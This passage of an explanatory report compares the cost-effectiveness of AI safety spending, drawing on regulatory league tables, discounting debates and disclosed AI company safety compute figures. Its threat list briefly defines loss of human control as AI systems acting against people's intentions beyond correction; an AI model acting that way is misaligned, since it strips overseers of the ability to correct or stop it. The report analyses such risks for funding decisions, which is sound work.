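# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of AI safety measures across different threats

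## What it means to compare safety measures by cost and harm averted

Comparing AI safety measures by cost-effectiveness means working out how much harm each one prevents for its cost, then comparing the results, even across very different dangers. AI companies, governments and foundations pay for many kinds of protection, including filters that keep a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and research on keeping AI systems under human control. An intervention here means any measure meant to reduce a harm. Money, researchers and chips used for one intervention can't be used for another, so somebody has to choose. The question is whether safety money goes where it averts the most harm or to the threats that attract attention.

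A threat model is a description of how AI leads to harm, including who or what causes the harm and who suffers it. Threat models for AI fall into five broad groups.

- Everyday harm to users happens in the ordinary use of AI products, for instance when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or deepens someone's mental crisis.
- In a cyberattack, criminals or states use AI to break into computer systems, at the expense of whoever depends on them.
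- In a biological attack, a person or group uses AI to help make and release a pathogen.
- Loss of human control means that AI systems act against people's intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.
- Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain a hold over a state or an economy that nobody else can check.

Economists use the word salience for the attention a danger draws, through news, vivid events or dread, regardless of its expected harm. There is some reason to distrust salience as a guide to how much harm a danger will do. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the standard illustration, a study in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope neglect. The guide also cites the more than $700,000 that the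 public gave for a girl who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. Neither case involves AI. A danger can be both salient and large, and finding out which dangers are both requires estimating the harm from each.

### The units

Expected harm is the probability of each outcome times its severity, summed over outcomes. A danger with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 5,000 people, and no other effect, has an expected harm of 50 deaths a year, the same as a danger that kills exactly 50 people every year.

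The cost-effectiveness ratio divides the cost of an intervention by the harm it averts, so a lower ratio is better. Health planners have used such ratios for decades. The World Bank's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2006) reports that in South Asia, training volunteers and lay people as first responders to accidents costs about $128 per life saved, compared with about $1,100 for a community ambulance. A list of interventions ranked by this ratio is called a league table.

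Counting lives gives the deaths of a baby and a pensioner equal weight, while counting life-years, the years a person would otherwise have lived, gives the baby's death more. In an example from GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator, the death of an infant boy with a life expectancy of 80 means 80 life-years lost and the death of a 45-year-old woman means 38, so one infant death is about as bad as two adult deaths. Some analysts also discount, giving distant years less weight than near ones. At 3 percent a year, the rate used in the World Bank publication, 80 years of life count as about 30, and the gap between the baby and the adult narrows considerably.

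Neither unit counts harm that does not kill. Health economists account for illness by giving each disability a weight between 0 and 1 and subtracting it from the value of a year in full health. Without a step like this, as the World Bank points out, preventing river blindness would look almost worthless, because the disease blinds far more people than it kills. Both units also miss much everyday harm to chatbot users, and they miss even more of the harm from concentration of power, which could do enormous damage without killing anyone. Including such harms requires someone to decide how much of one outcome is worth how much of another. In 2017, GiveWell estimated that it cost about $7,000 to avert a young child's death with malaria nets and about $1,200 to double a household's consumption for a year. More fieldwork could not have settled which was the better purchase. GiveWell asked its staff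 for their values and then checked the results against weights closer to those that governments use. The results for most of its top charities changed little, but the figure for antiretroviral therapy, which mainly extends adult lives, fell to about a quarter of what it had been.

### Ranking a budget, or deciding whether to spend

Cost-effectiveness analysis ranks ways to spend a given budget. Much of its appeal is that it doesn't require putting a price on a life. However, it cannot determine whether the top-ranked option is worth funding, or how far down the ranking to keep funding.

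Economists use cost-benefit analysis, which also converts benefits into dollars, and a measure passes if its benefits exceed its costs. They value deaths averted using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a population will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million. This value applies to small risks, and the EPA cautions against reading it as what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses a value of $14.2 million.

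A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still leave many people worse off, because the test compares only total costs and total benefits. EPA treats the result as one input among several. Official support for the method in the United States has also weakened recently. Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993, but Robinson recounts in *Guidance is not enough* that the Trump administration rescinded the latest update of the government's guidance in January 2025. A year later, Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that EPA would stop putting a dollar value on health when it sets limits on air pollution. Without those values, the agency can no longer run a full cost-benefit test on the limits, though it could still rank them by cost per life saved.

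### Three threats with the same budget

Three hypothetical threats each have a safety programme that costs $50 million a year. Threat A kills an expected 1,000 people a year, and its programme prevents 10 percent of those deaths. Threat B kills an expected 400 people a year, and its programme prevents half of those deaths. Threat C kills no one in almost every year, but has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing 100 million people, and its programme removes 1 percent of that risk.

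| Threat | Expected deaths a year | Share removed | Expected deaths averted a year | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $500,000 |
| B | 400 | 50% | 200 | $250,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $500,000 |

B is the smallest threat, but spending on it averts the most harm per dollar. C is 25 times as large as B by expected deaths, yet a dollar spent on it averts half as much harm. The size of a threat determines only how much harm there is to avert, and cost-effectiveness depends just as heavily on how much of that harm the money can prevent. Someone who knew only the second column would fund these programmes in roughly the reverse of the right order.

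Real programmes show the same thing, though less starkly. NCPA, a US think tank, estimated how many life-years could be saved by different ways of dividing the roughly $210 million a year that Americans were spending on ten health and safety measures. The existing division saved 7,645. Starting with the measures that affect the most people would have saved 8,999, and starting with the most cost-effective would have saved 9,325. Ranking by cost-effectiveness would therefore have saved 22 percent more than existing practice but only 4 percent more than ranking by people affected, partly because much of the money went to heart transplants under both rules. Broader studies of safety regulation found far larger gaps.

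The example also has a weak point in its estimate for C. Analysts can check A's thousand deaths a year against death records, but they can't check a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that way, because a threat that rare has most likely never occurred in the period the records cover. If the guess is ten times too high, C kills 1,000 people a year in expectation, its programme averts 10 deaths, and the cost per life saved rises to $5 million, which puts C far behind the other two. If the guess is ten times too low, the cost is $50,000 and C is easily the best of the three. The ranking therefore depends on a guess, and the problem is worse when losses have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average.

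The cost-benefit verdict on C is much more robust than its place in the ranking. At $5 million per life, C still passes against the Transportation Department's $14.2 million, and it would fail only if the guessed probability were more than 28 times too high. So a funder could be fairly confident that C is worth paying for and have almost no idea whether it should come before A.

### Why the last dollar matters

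The ratios in the table are averages over the whole $50 million. A funder with new money needs to know the marginal cost-effectiveness, or the harm averted by the next dollar, which can be very different. Suppose the first $10 million of B's programme averts 180 of its 200 deaths and the remaining $40 million averts the other 20. The average is still $250,000 per death averted, but the last $40 million averts deaths at $2 million each. If A's programme averts deaths at a steady $500,000 each, the next dollar should go to A, even though B ranks higher in the table.

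A fixed budget averts the most harm when the last dollar spent on each funded threat averts the same amount. Suppose the last million dollars spent on one threat averts two deaths and the last million spent on another averts four. Moving a million from the first to the second loses two lives and saves about four. As more money moves, the programme gaining it uses up its best opportunities and its marginal return falls, while the programme losing it cuts its least useful work and its marginal return rises. Moving money stops helping when the two returns are equal. In symbols, if H(x) is the harm averted by spending x on a threat, the best split makes the slope H′(x) equal for every threat that gets any money. A threat whose first dollar averts less than that gets nothing. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Where should the money go* applies a practical version of this rule to health programmes.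 If funding is efficient, the sums spent to save one life should be similar across programmes, and if they differ widely, the same money could have saved more people.

Equalizing returns at the margin can mean giving threats unequal budgets while still funding the less promising ones. The right split depends on how fast returns fall as spending rises. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues on theoretical grounds that returns are roughly logarithmic in a field with many unlike problems, so each doubling of total resources adds the same benefit. He assumes that the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Solving the next layer of problems, each ten times as hard, then costs ten times as much and adds the same benefit as the layer before. If that holds, each threat's share of the budget should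 be proportional to the benefit of doubling its funding. For example, if each doubling averts 300 deaths on one threat and 100 on another, the first should get three quarters of the budget and the second one quarter, whatever the budget's size.

Some evidence supports this pattern. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that expanding vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, while the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. But Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field, and he excludes cases where one discovery is worth far more than the next. Much AI safety research is young, and some of it is a search for one decisive advance, so the approximation may fit it badly. Returns can even rise at first. A testing laboratory with a tenth of the staff it needs may do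 much less than a tenth of the work, in which case splitting money evenly among several understaffed laboratories is worse than fully staffing one.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Hardly anyone can draw the curve H(x) for a real threat. Funders who want to compare causes anyway often fall back on three features. Importance, or scale, is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability, or solvability, is how far extra effort would go towards solving it. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem receives already. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three features so that they multiply:

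harm averted per extra dollar = (harm averted ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving marginal cost-effectiveness. In threat C, for example, solving 1 percent of the problem averts 100 expected deaths. Suppose that doubling the effort would solve another 1 percent and cost $50 million. Multiplying the terms gives 100 deaths averted for $50 million, or $500,000 per life again. A funder who looks for big, solvable, neglected problems is therefore looking for places where the next dollar averts more harm than it would elsewhere. This is the equal-return rule with rough guesses in place of curves.

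The factors multiply to give the ratio, so anyone who can estimate the ratio directly doesn't need them. 80,000 Hours recommends the framework when direct estimates are very hard to make, and gives political advocacy, original research and fields without well-studied interventions as examples. Much AI safety work falls into these categories.

Neglectedness is the most disputed factor. Its use assumes that the first money into a field takes the easiest gains, so it misleads where returns do not diminish. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns in altruistic work than among firms in a market. A problem may also receive little money because capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad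 reasons for staying away.

The scores are also coarse. 80,000 Hours uses a scale on which two points represent a factor of ten, and it is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of a hundred. By that standard, B's twofold lead is too small to rank it above A with reasonable confidence. The World Bank similarly advises comparing ordinary health ratios by order of magnitude rather than relying on the exact figures.

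How someone draws the boundaries of a problem can change the result as much as any of this. A narrow problem chosen for its promise will nearly always score higher than a broad one, just as malaria scores higher than global health. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could easily look better than work on loss of human control simply because screening is a single promising measure, while work on loss of control is an entire field that includes weak projects.

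## What studies of safety regulation found, and how far to trust them

Economists have estimated the cost per life saved for hundreds of real safety measures, most of them in the United States. The estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more, so it seems that moving money between measures could save many lives. Critics have since shown that part of this difference came from how the economists handled the numbers.

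### Morrall's 44 rules

The best-known league table of safety rules is in Morrall's 1986 paper *A Review of the Record*, which ranked 44 rules by cost per life saved. Morrall was an economist at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews new federal regulations, and he wanted to judge new proposals against past rules. Agencies had issued many hundreds of health and safety rules in the previous 20 years, but he could find only sketchy figures for most of them. Of the 44 with reasonably complete data, 26 were final rules, 10 were proposals and 8 were rules that an agency had rejected.

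He generally started from the agency's own forecast of costs and deaths averted. Since many rules do more than prevent deaths, he subtracted the money value of benefits such as avoided property damage from the cost. He also counted 50 avoided hospitalizations, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one life saved:

cost per life saved = (cost − money value of other benefits) ÷ (deaths averted + hospitalizations averted ÷ 50 + disabilities averted ÷ 2)

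Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year, prevents $10 million of property damage, and averts 6 deaths and 100 hospitalizations. Subtracting the property savings leaves a net cost of $40 million. Counting the 100 hospitalizations as 2 deaths brings the total to 8, so the rule costs $5 million per life saved. Dividing the full cost by deaths alone would give more than $8 million. Morrall also discounted both costs and benefits at 10 percent a year.

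These are some of the rows from his list, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved*.

| Rule | Year | Status | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns | 1967 | Final | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Air bags or automatic seat belts | 1984 | Final | 1,850 | $300,000 |
| Chloroform and similar chemicals in drinking water | 1979 | Final | 322 | $300,000 |
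| Flammable children's sleepwear | 1973 | Final | 106 | $1.3 million |
| Asbestos at work, first rule | 1972 | Final | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Asbestos at work, later rule | 1986 | Final | 74.7 | $89.3 million |
| Arsenic at work | 1978 | Final | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| The drug DES in cattle feed | 1979 | Final | 68 | $132 million |
| Benzene from maleic anhydride plants | 1984 | Rejected | 0.029 | $820 million |
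| Formaldehyde at work | 1985 | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

Even among the final rules, the most expensive rule cost over a thousand times as much per life saved as the cheapest. Four motor vehicle design rules accounted for 75 percent of the 5,381 lives that the 26 final rules were meant to save each year. The two asbestos rules, both from the workplace safety agency OSHA, also fit the idea of diminishing returns, since the later one cost 12 times as much per life saved as the earlier one.

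To judge which rules were worth having, Morrall collected 16 studies of the value of a statistical life, whose estimates ranged from $400,000 to $9.7 million. By that standard, he thought about half of the final rules were worth their cost. Ten of the final rules cost $19 million or more per life saved, and he thought these very likely wasted resources.

Morrall also found that the median final or proposed rule against accidents cost $500,000 per life saved, while the median rule against cancer cost $37.6 million. At those rates, a billion dollars would save about 2,000 lives if spent on accident rules and 27 if spent on cancer rules. He attributed much of the difference to the law, because safety statutes required "reasonable" measures while health statutes required something close to absolute protection.

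The ratios are averages, and Morrall had no data for marginal ones. He saw how much that might matter in OSHA's proposed rule to prevent grain dust explosions, which would cost an average of $2.8 million per life saved. Most of the lives saved would be at large export elevators, while most of the cost would fall on small country ones. Regulating only the large elevators would therefore have cost much less per life saved than the table shows, and extending the rule to the small ones would have cost much more for each additional life.

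### From 44 rules to 587 measures

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues at Harvard, covered medicine as well as regulation. They defined an intervention as any change in behaviour or technology that lowers the chance of premature death in a specified group of people. This includes vaccinations, doctors' advice to stop smoking, fire safety and limits on industrial emissions. A team of 20 searched for published economic analyses in English that applied to the United States and gave figures for costs and benefits.

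The original analysts had used a variety of methods, so the Harvard team set its own definitions and revised the published estimates to fit them where it could. It measured net resource cost per year of life saved, subtracting any savings from spending. For example, advising pregnant women to stop smoking takes up doctors' time, but it prevents enough expensive illness in mothers and babies to save money overall. The team counted costs no matter who paid them and discounted future years of life at 5 percent.

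The search found 587 interventions, ranging from ones that saved money to ones that cost more than $10 billion per life-year. The median cost was $42,000 per life-year. Medical measures had a median of $19,000 and injury prevention $48,000. The median for control of toxic substances was $2.8 million, 58 times the median for injury prevention.

A measure that costs little per life-year saved can still have a high total cost. Tengs wrote in an account for NCPA that screening women aged 50 to 65 for breast cancer every three years and treating the cases found would cost $26.1 million a year and save 9,764 life-years, or about $2,700 per life-year. Controlling radioactive emissions at surface uranium mines cost only about $1 million a year but saved one life-year every four years, at $3.9 million per life-year.

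The medians are based on the measures analysts chose to study, so a measure that no one ever adopts counts as much as seat belts do. To find out how well the country was spending its money, Tengs needed to know which measures were in use.

### Where the 60,000 lives came from

Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, tried to answer that in a 1996 study. They kept the 185 interventions that had national figures for annual cost and effect, and asked experts what share of the people who could benefit from each one already received it. They then multiplied the full cost by that share to estimate current spending. For instance, screening all black newborns for sickle cell anaemia would have cost about $227,000 a year, and 80 percent were already being screened, so they estimated current spending at about $181,500.

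Together, the 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years. Tengs and Graham calculated the effect of spending the same money in order of cost-effectiveness, funding each measure in full before moving to the next. This would save 1,230,000 life-years, about 636,000 more. They put the gain at 60,200 extra lives a year, which works out to between 10 and 11 discounted years per life. They also calculated the cheapest way to save as many lives as before. It would free $31.1 billion a year, more than the whole original budget, which is possible only because some of the measures save more money than they cost.

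Tengs found no relationship between a measure's cost-effectiveness and how widely people used it. She found the same in a separate analysis of 139 government regulations. Those regulations cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 life-years. Dividing the same money among them in the best way would have saved 211,000.

Graham began calling the 60,000 lives "statistical murder" and cited the figure to the US Senate as evidence that federal regulation needed reform. But most of those lives had little to do with regulators. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, examined Tengs's doctoral thesis, on which the study drew, and found that more than half of the gain was in medicine. Toxin control contributed about 5 percent of the gain, and moving EPA's money between its own programs would have produced less than 2 percent.

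### Spending that never happened

Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised a more damaging objection to the study. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental ones under EPA's authority, and EPA had put only 11 of them into effect. It had rejected or never proposed most of the others, and a court had struck down 21 bans on asbestos products. Yet Tengs testified that the study assumed that only 20 of the 185 were not used at all. So at least 59 measures that no agency required must have entered the calculation as though somebody was paying for them.

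This matters because a reallocation can only use money that is being spent. Suppose the list includes a pollution control that never took effect, with an estimated cost of $100 million a year and benefit of 20 life-years. An analyst who moves the $100 million to a programme that saves a life-year for $10,000 will report a gain of nearly 10,000 life-years, but the gain isn't real because nobody was spending the $100 million.

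Tengs replied that the experts had reported some use of these controls even without regulation. Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would voluntarily adopt measures that cost millions of dollars per life-year and mostly benefit other people. Her argument seems stronger, particularly because Tengs's own table for NCPA listed one of the overturned asbestos bans as 100 percent implemented.

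The error probably damaged the headline number's reputation more than it changed the number, though. If the $4.11 billion covers all the regulations in the study, spending that never happened can't make up more than about a fifth of the $21.4 billion. The best allocation buys the cheapest life-years first, so cutting its budget by a fifth removes at most a fifth of its 1,230,000 life-years. That would still leave a gain of roughly 400,000 over the original 592,000. So there may well have been tens of thousands of lives to save, if the experts were right about medicine and injuries, but the study can't support the claim that regulation was causing those deaths.

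Heinzerling also noticed that the same measure often appeared more than once, with figures from different analysts. Controls on arsenic from glass plants cost $2.3 million per life-year in one entry and $51 million in another. A ban on a type of foam insulation was listed at both $11,000 and $220,000. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appeared five times in the reallocation study. If the calculation treated duplicates as separate programmes, it could show a saving that came only from using the lower estimate for the same measure.

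Her other complaints were about what the studies left out. Both counted only years of life, so a rule got no credit for preventing nonfatal illness or protecting wildlife. For toxic substances, cancer deaths were often the only ones anyone could quantify, and the rest counted as zero. Tengs and Graham acknowledged that many of their measures had other benefits, but their rankings didn't include them. The coverage was also narrow. Fifty of the 90 environmental measures fell under a single section of the Clean Air Act, which Congress had rewritten in 1990.

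### Discounting lives

Heinzerling attacked Morrall's table in a 1998 article, *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions*. Donohue, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, accepted much of her criticism. He agreed that she was right to question whether the 44 rules were representative, and that Morrall's figures were consistently less favorable to the rules than the agencies' own, as Morrall himself had acknowledged. In 12 cases Morrall replaced an agency's estimate with one from a published study, and for accident rules he often cut an assumed effectiveness of 100 percent to about 50. Several of the worst-performing rules had never taken effect, which could as easily mean that the regulatory system was working as that it was failing. After allowing for all this, Heinzerling reduced the number of rules that cost too much from 22 of the 44 to 11.

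When she then stopped discounting future lives, the 11 fell to 2. A cancer rule usually costs money now and prevents deaths decades later, so the discount rate greatly affects its estimated cost-effectiveness. The table below uses the example of a rule that spends $5 million today for each death it prevents 30 years from now.

| Discount rate | Weight of a death averted in 30 years | Cost per life saved |
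|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $5 million |
| 3% | 0.41 | $12 million |
| 5% | 0.23 | $22 million |
| 7% | 0.13 | $38 million |
| 10% | 0.06 | $87 million |

At Morrall's 10 percent, then, a rule that many governments would happily adopt looks like one of the worst on his list.

Two arguments support discounting future lives at some positive rate. Morrall pointed out that if analysts discount costs but not lives, a rule that saves 100 people in ten years would rank above an equally costly one that saves 99 people now. Tengs cited the related Keeler-Cretin paradox. Suppose $1 million saves one life today. Invested at 5 percent, the money would double in about 14 years and could then save two lives. After another 14 years it could save four. If future lives count as much as present ones, waiting always looks better, so the money would never go to saving anyone.

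Heinzerling answered that the cost of saving a life may rise in the meantime, and that a factory can't go back 14 years from now and prevent today's pollution. She also doesn't think any real official would keep the money in the bank forever. Her strongest example is that, at a 5 percent discount rate, a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death today.

Donohue thought that a 10 percent discount rate could well be too high, but that a rate of zero exaggerated the merits of regulation as much as Morrall had exaggerated its faults. He recommended a reasonable positive rate or a range of them. A range seems sensible, because readers can then see which rankings depend on the rate. The choice matters much less for harms in the near future. Over five years, even a 10 percent rate reduces the weight given to a life by only 38 percent.

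### Which findings hold up

Morrall's gap between accident and cancer rules is the finding most sensitive to discounting. Among his 26 final rules alone, the median accident rule costs $500,000 per life saved and the median cancer rule about $27 million, 54 times as much. If every cancer death came 30 years after the spending, removing the discount would lower the cancer median to about $1.6 million, roughly three times the accident median. Discounting could therefore explain most of the gap, though this estimate is close to the upper limit because the real delays vary by rule and many are surely shorter.

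Morrall would say that other errors run the opposite way. In his view, agencies routinely overestimated cancer risks, and he couldn't fully correct for it. Cancer also tends to kill older people than accidents do, so counting life-years would make the cancer rules look worse. In *Saving Lives* (2003), Morrall extended his list to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001, and wrote that most of the specific criticism rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He again found wide differences in cost-effectiveness, and rules against accidents and heart disease were still more cost-effective than rules against cancer.

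The wide spread in cost-effectiveness is better supported. Limits on chloroform in drinking water cost $300,000 per life saved, while the ban on DES in cattle feed cost $132 million, 440 times as much. Both were final rules, and both aimed to prevent cancer, so discounting affects them in much the same way. Disagreement between analysts is more likely to create false differences, since duplicate estimates for the same measure in Tengs's data differed by a factor of about 20. A tenfold gap between two measures in a league table is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but a gap of several hundredfold is hard to explain by disagreement between analysts.

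Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child’s life* also reports very large differences in cost-effectiveness across health, education, social policy and efforts to cut greenhouse gases.

In *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement*, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) tried to discredit the best-known numerical evidence that regulators choose badly, and they made a good case. A wide spread in cost-effectiveness among studied measures shows that choosing well can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how badly regulators are choosing, because that depends on which measures they adopted and rejected.

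### The budget office tries again

OMB published its own league tables, starting in 1992 with one that covered 50 rules. A later table, in OMB's *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*, covered only ten rules from 1995 to 2000 but addressed several of the old problems. It ranked rules by cost per life-year. It mostly used a discount rate of 7 percent, but used 5 percent for life-years under EPA rules. It also gave ranges and noted what the estimates left out.

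A rule on padding the insides of cars shows how a cost per life-year is calculated. The highway safety agency expected the padding to cost $640 million a year and to prevent 873 to 1,045 deaths a year once every car had it. Cars last for years, so OMB discounted the prevented deaths back to the year of manufacture, which left 611 to 732. It valued the injuries avoided at $220 million to $324 million and subtracted that from the cost. The average victim was about 40 and had a remaining life expectancy of 39 years, or about 13.3 years after discounting. The result was $50,000 to $53,000 per life-year in 2001 dollars.

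Estimates for other rules were much less certain. Better restraints for children in cars cost between $105,000 and $331,000 per life-year. An OSHA rule on the solvent methylene chloride cost $1.16 million per life-year, not counting several kinds of harm that nobody had quantified. Estimates for an EPA rule on by-products of disinfecting drinking water ranged from below zero to infinity, so a single number could have ranked it first or last. EPA thought the rule might save 5,130 life-years a year and more than pay for itself, or might cost up to $764 million and save no one.

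OMB noted that safety rules tended to do better than health rules here too, although ten rules that it hadn't chosen at random are weak evidence. It also pointed out a problem that the reallocation studies had overlooked, which is that a high rank for a rule already in force may be no use because an agency often can't adopt more of it. Once every new car has a collapsible steering column, spending more on steering columns saves no more lives. OMB therefore thought league tables most useful for rules still under consideration, provided that analysts finish the tables before agencies decide.

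### When a safety rule costs lives

Spending on safety leaves people with less money to look after their own health, and at some level of cost this does more harm than the measure prevents. *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994), by the economist Kip Viscusi, gives a formula for that level:

cost that leads to one death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar that people spend on health

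Suppose the value of a statistical life is $10 million. People who weigh money against risk at that rate will spend on their own health until another $10 million would prevent about one death. If they spend 10 cents of each extra dollar on health, a rule that costs them $100 million will reduce their health spending by $10 million and so cause about one death. A rule that costs more than $100 million per life saved will therefore cause more deaths than it prevents.

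Viscusi's 1994 estimate was $30 million to $70 million. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) raised it to between $75.4 million and $123.2 million. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) gives the most recent range, $83.1 million to $133.8 million in 2019 dollars, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

Researchers who directly study how death rates vary with income get much lower numbers, between $8 million and $26 million. Broughel and Viscusi think those are too low. Sick people tend to earn less, which explains part of the link between low income and early death.

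Government officials have used the idea at least once, in 1992, when OMB held up an OSHA rule on air contaminants in construction and shipyards because its rough calculation showed that the rule might cause more deaths than it prevented. Congress called two OMB analysts to testify. The General Accounting Office, the government's auditor, objected that OMB had a correlation between income and mortality but no proof that one caused the other.

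The evidence on whether higher income lowers mortality is still mixed. One study found that deaths fell by 2 percent in US counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened and brought in money. One study of Swedish lottery winners found that a windfall lowered the chance of dying, but another found no effect on adult mortality. A change in US pension law produced higher death rates in the group that received more. Broughel and Viscusi suggest that income matters most in childhood and that its effect takes a long time to appear, which would explain why short studies of adults miss it and would make it very hard to measure. The formula avoids this problem only by assuming that people's health spending saves lives at the rate they think it does.

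The test is weak in any case. A measure that costs $50 million per life saved passes it easily, yet that is more than three times the value the Department of Transportation puts on saving a life. Morrall's three most expensive final rules, on asbestos, arsenic and DES, all cost more per life saved than Viscusi's 1994 range. But those figures discount future lives saved at 10 percent a year. If the arsenic rule prevents deaths 30 years after the spending, its cost per life saved falls from $92.5 million to $5.3 million without the discount, and a rule that seemed to cause more deaths than it prevented saves many more people than it harms.

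The Mercatus Center points out that agencies mostly leave this effect out of their analyses. The effect makes little difference for measures whose cost per life saved is near the usual value of a life. At the 2021 midpoint, a programme that costs $10 million per life saved loses about one life for every eleven it saves.

### What an analyst needs to know

All of these studies depended on three kinds of information: how many people a hazard was killing, how many were exposed to it, and what it would cost to comply with the rule. This information was easy to get for cars, because officials record crash deaths, the number of cars is roughly known, and a manufacturer can price a steering column. It was much harder to get for workplace chemicals. When Morrall corrected OSHA's figure for ethylene oxide, a gas linked to cancer, he chose EPA's estimate because it came from studies of people, while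 OSHA had extrapolated from an animal experiment.

The information is often missing, even in a country that has required such analysis for decades. Morrall could use only 44 rules out of many hundreds, and Tengs had national figures for fewer than a third of her 587 interventions. *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* (McLaughlin and Mulligan, 2020) calls it a myth that most regulations come with numerical estimates of costs or benefits. League tables include only the rules that somebody could measure, and there is no reason to expect those rules to be the most important.

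Waiting for cost-benefit estimates can also do harm. *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, 2005) examines how the United States took lead out of petrol. EPA ordered the first large reductions in the 1970s as a precaution, without a study showing that the benefits exceeded the costs. Lead levels in people's blood then fell quickly, which supplied the data for a 1980s study showing that the benefits of removing the remaining lead far exceeded the costs. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis like to cite that later study. The paper makes a similar argument about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical that OSHA regulated strictly in 1974. A requirement to prove the benefits first would have blocked both rules.

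That is a reason not to require a ratio before acting, but the ratio is still as useful as ever once the data exist. The amount of data available varies greatly between AI threats. A company knows how many people use its chatbot, and researchers can count at least some of the deaths and injuries that result. Nobody has a record of deaths from loss of control over AI, or a count of the people exposed to an AI-assisted pathogen. Even the uncertain figures for arsenic and formaldehyde rest on more evidence than anything an analyst could put in the table for those threats today.

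## Where AI safety money, staff and computing power go

The cost of a safety measure is hard to find, though it should be easier to find than the benefit because someone has to pay it. Most spending on AI safety happens inside private companies that publish only a few totals, and much of it is computing time. The public figures show roughly who pays, but much less about which threats the money is meant to address.

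### What the companies have disclosed

The most useful single number comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and reported that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development (R&D) computing power, or compute, between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). R&D led by AI systems took about 12 percent. Anthropic also proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its compute.

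A single week is a small sample, because one large training run could lower the safety share for a month even if no safety project were cut. The percentage also leaves out salaries and the chips that serve customers.

Converting the share into dollars requires a total, and Anthropic's planned stock market listing has made some available. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). R&D World, a trade magazine, puts Anthropic's R&D spending over the same six months at $9.74 billion, more than Merck's or Eli Lilly's. Neither figure shows safety spending separately. R&D includes some compute and some compute serves customers, so adding the two figures would count part of the money twice.

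Spending has since risen fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, reports nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The July week falls in that quarter, when spending averaged about $770 million a week. If between a third and two thirds of that paid for R&D, 6 percent of the R&D spending comes to $15 million to $31 million for the week, or $800 million to $1.6 billion a year. The range for the R&D share is a guess, and the July week may not be typical, so the result is good only to an order of magnitude.

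Accounting figures may also understate what safety work costs the company, because when chips are scarce, a safety experiment can displace work worth more than the chips' rental price. In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in about $1.80 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, and more than that for every dollar spent on compute that served customers.

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the company's legal duty as a public benefit corporation to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The duty doesn't set an amount to spend on safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus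 is written to attract investors, so it is weak evidence about what the company would give up in a crisis. Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute. On the same assumptions as before, 6 percent of the R&D part would be $16 billion to $32 billion over the life of those contracts.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

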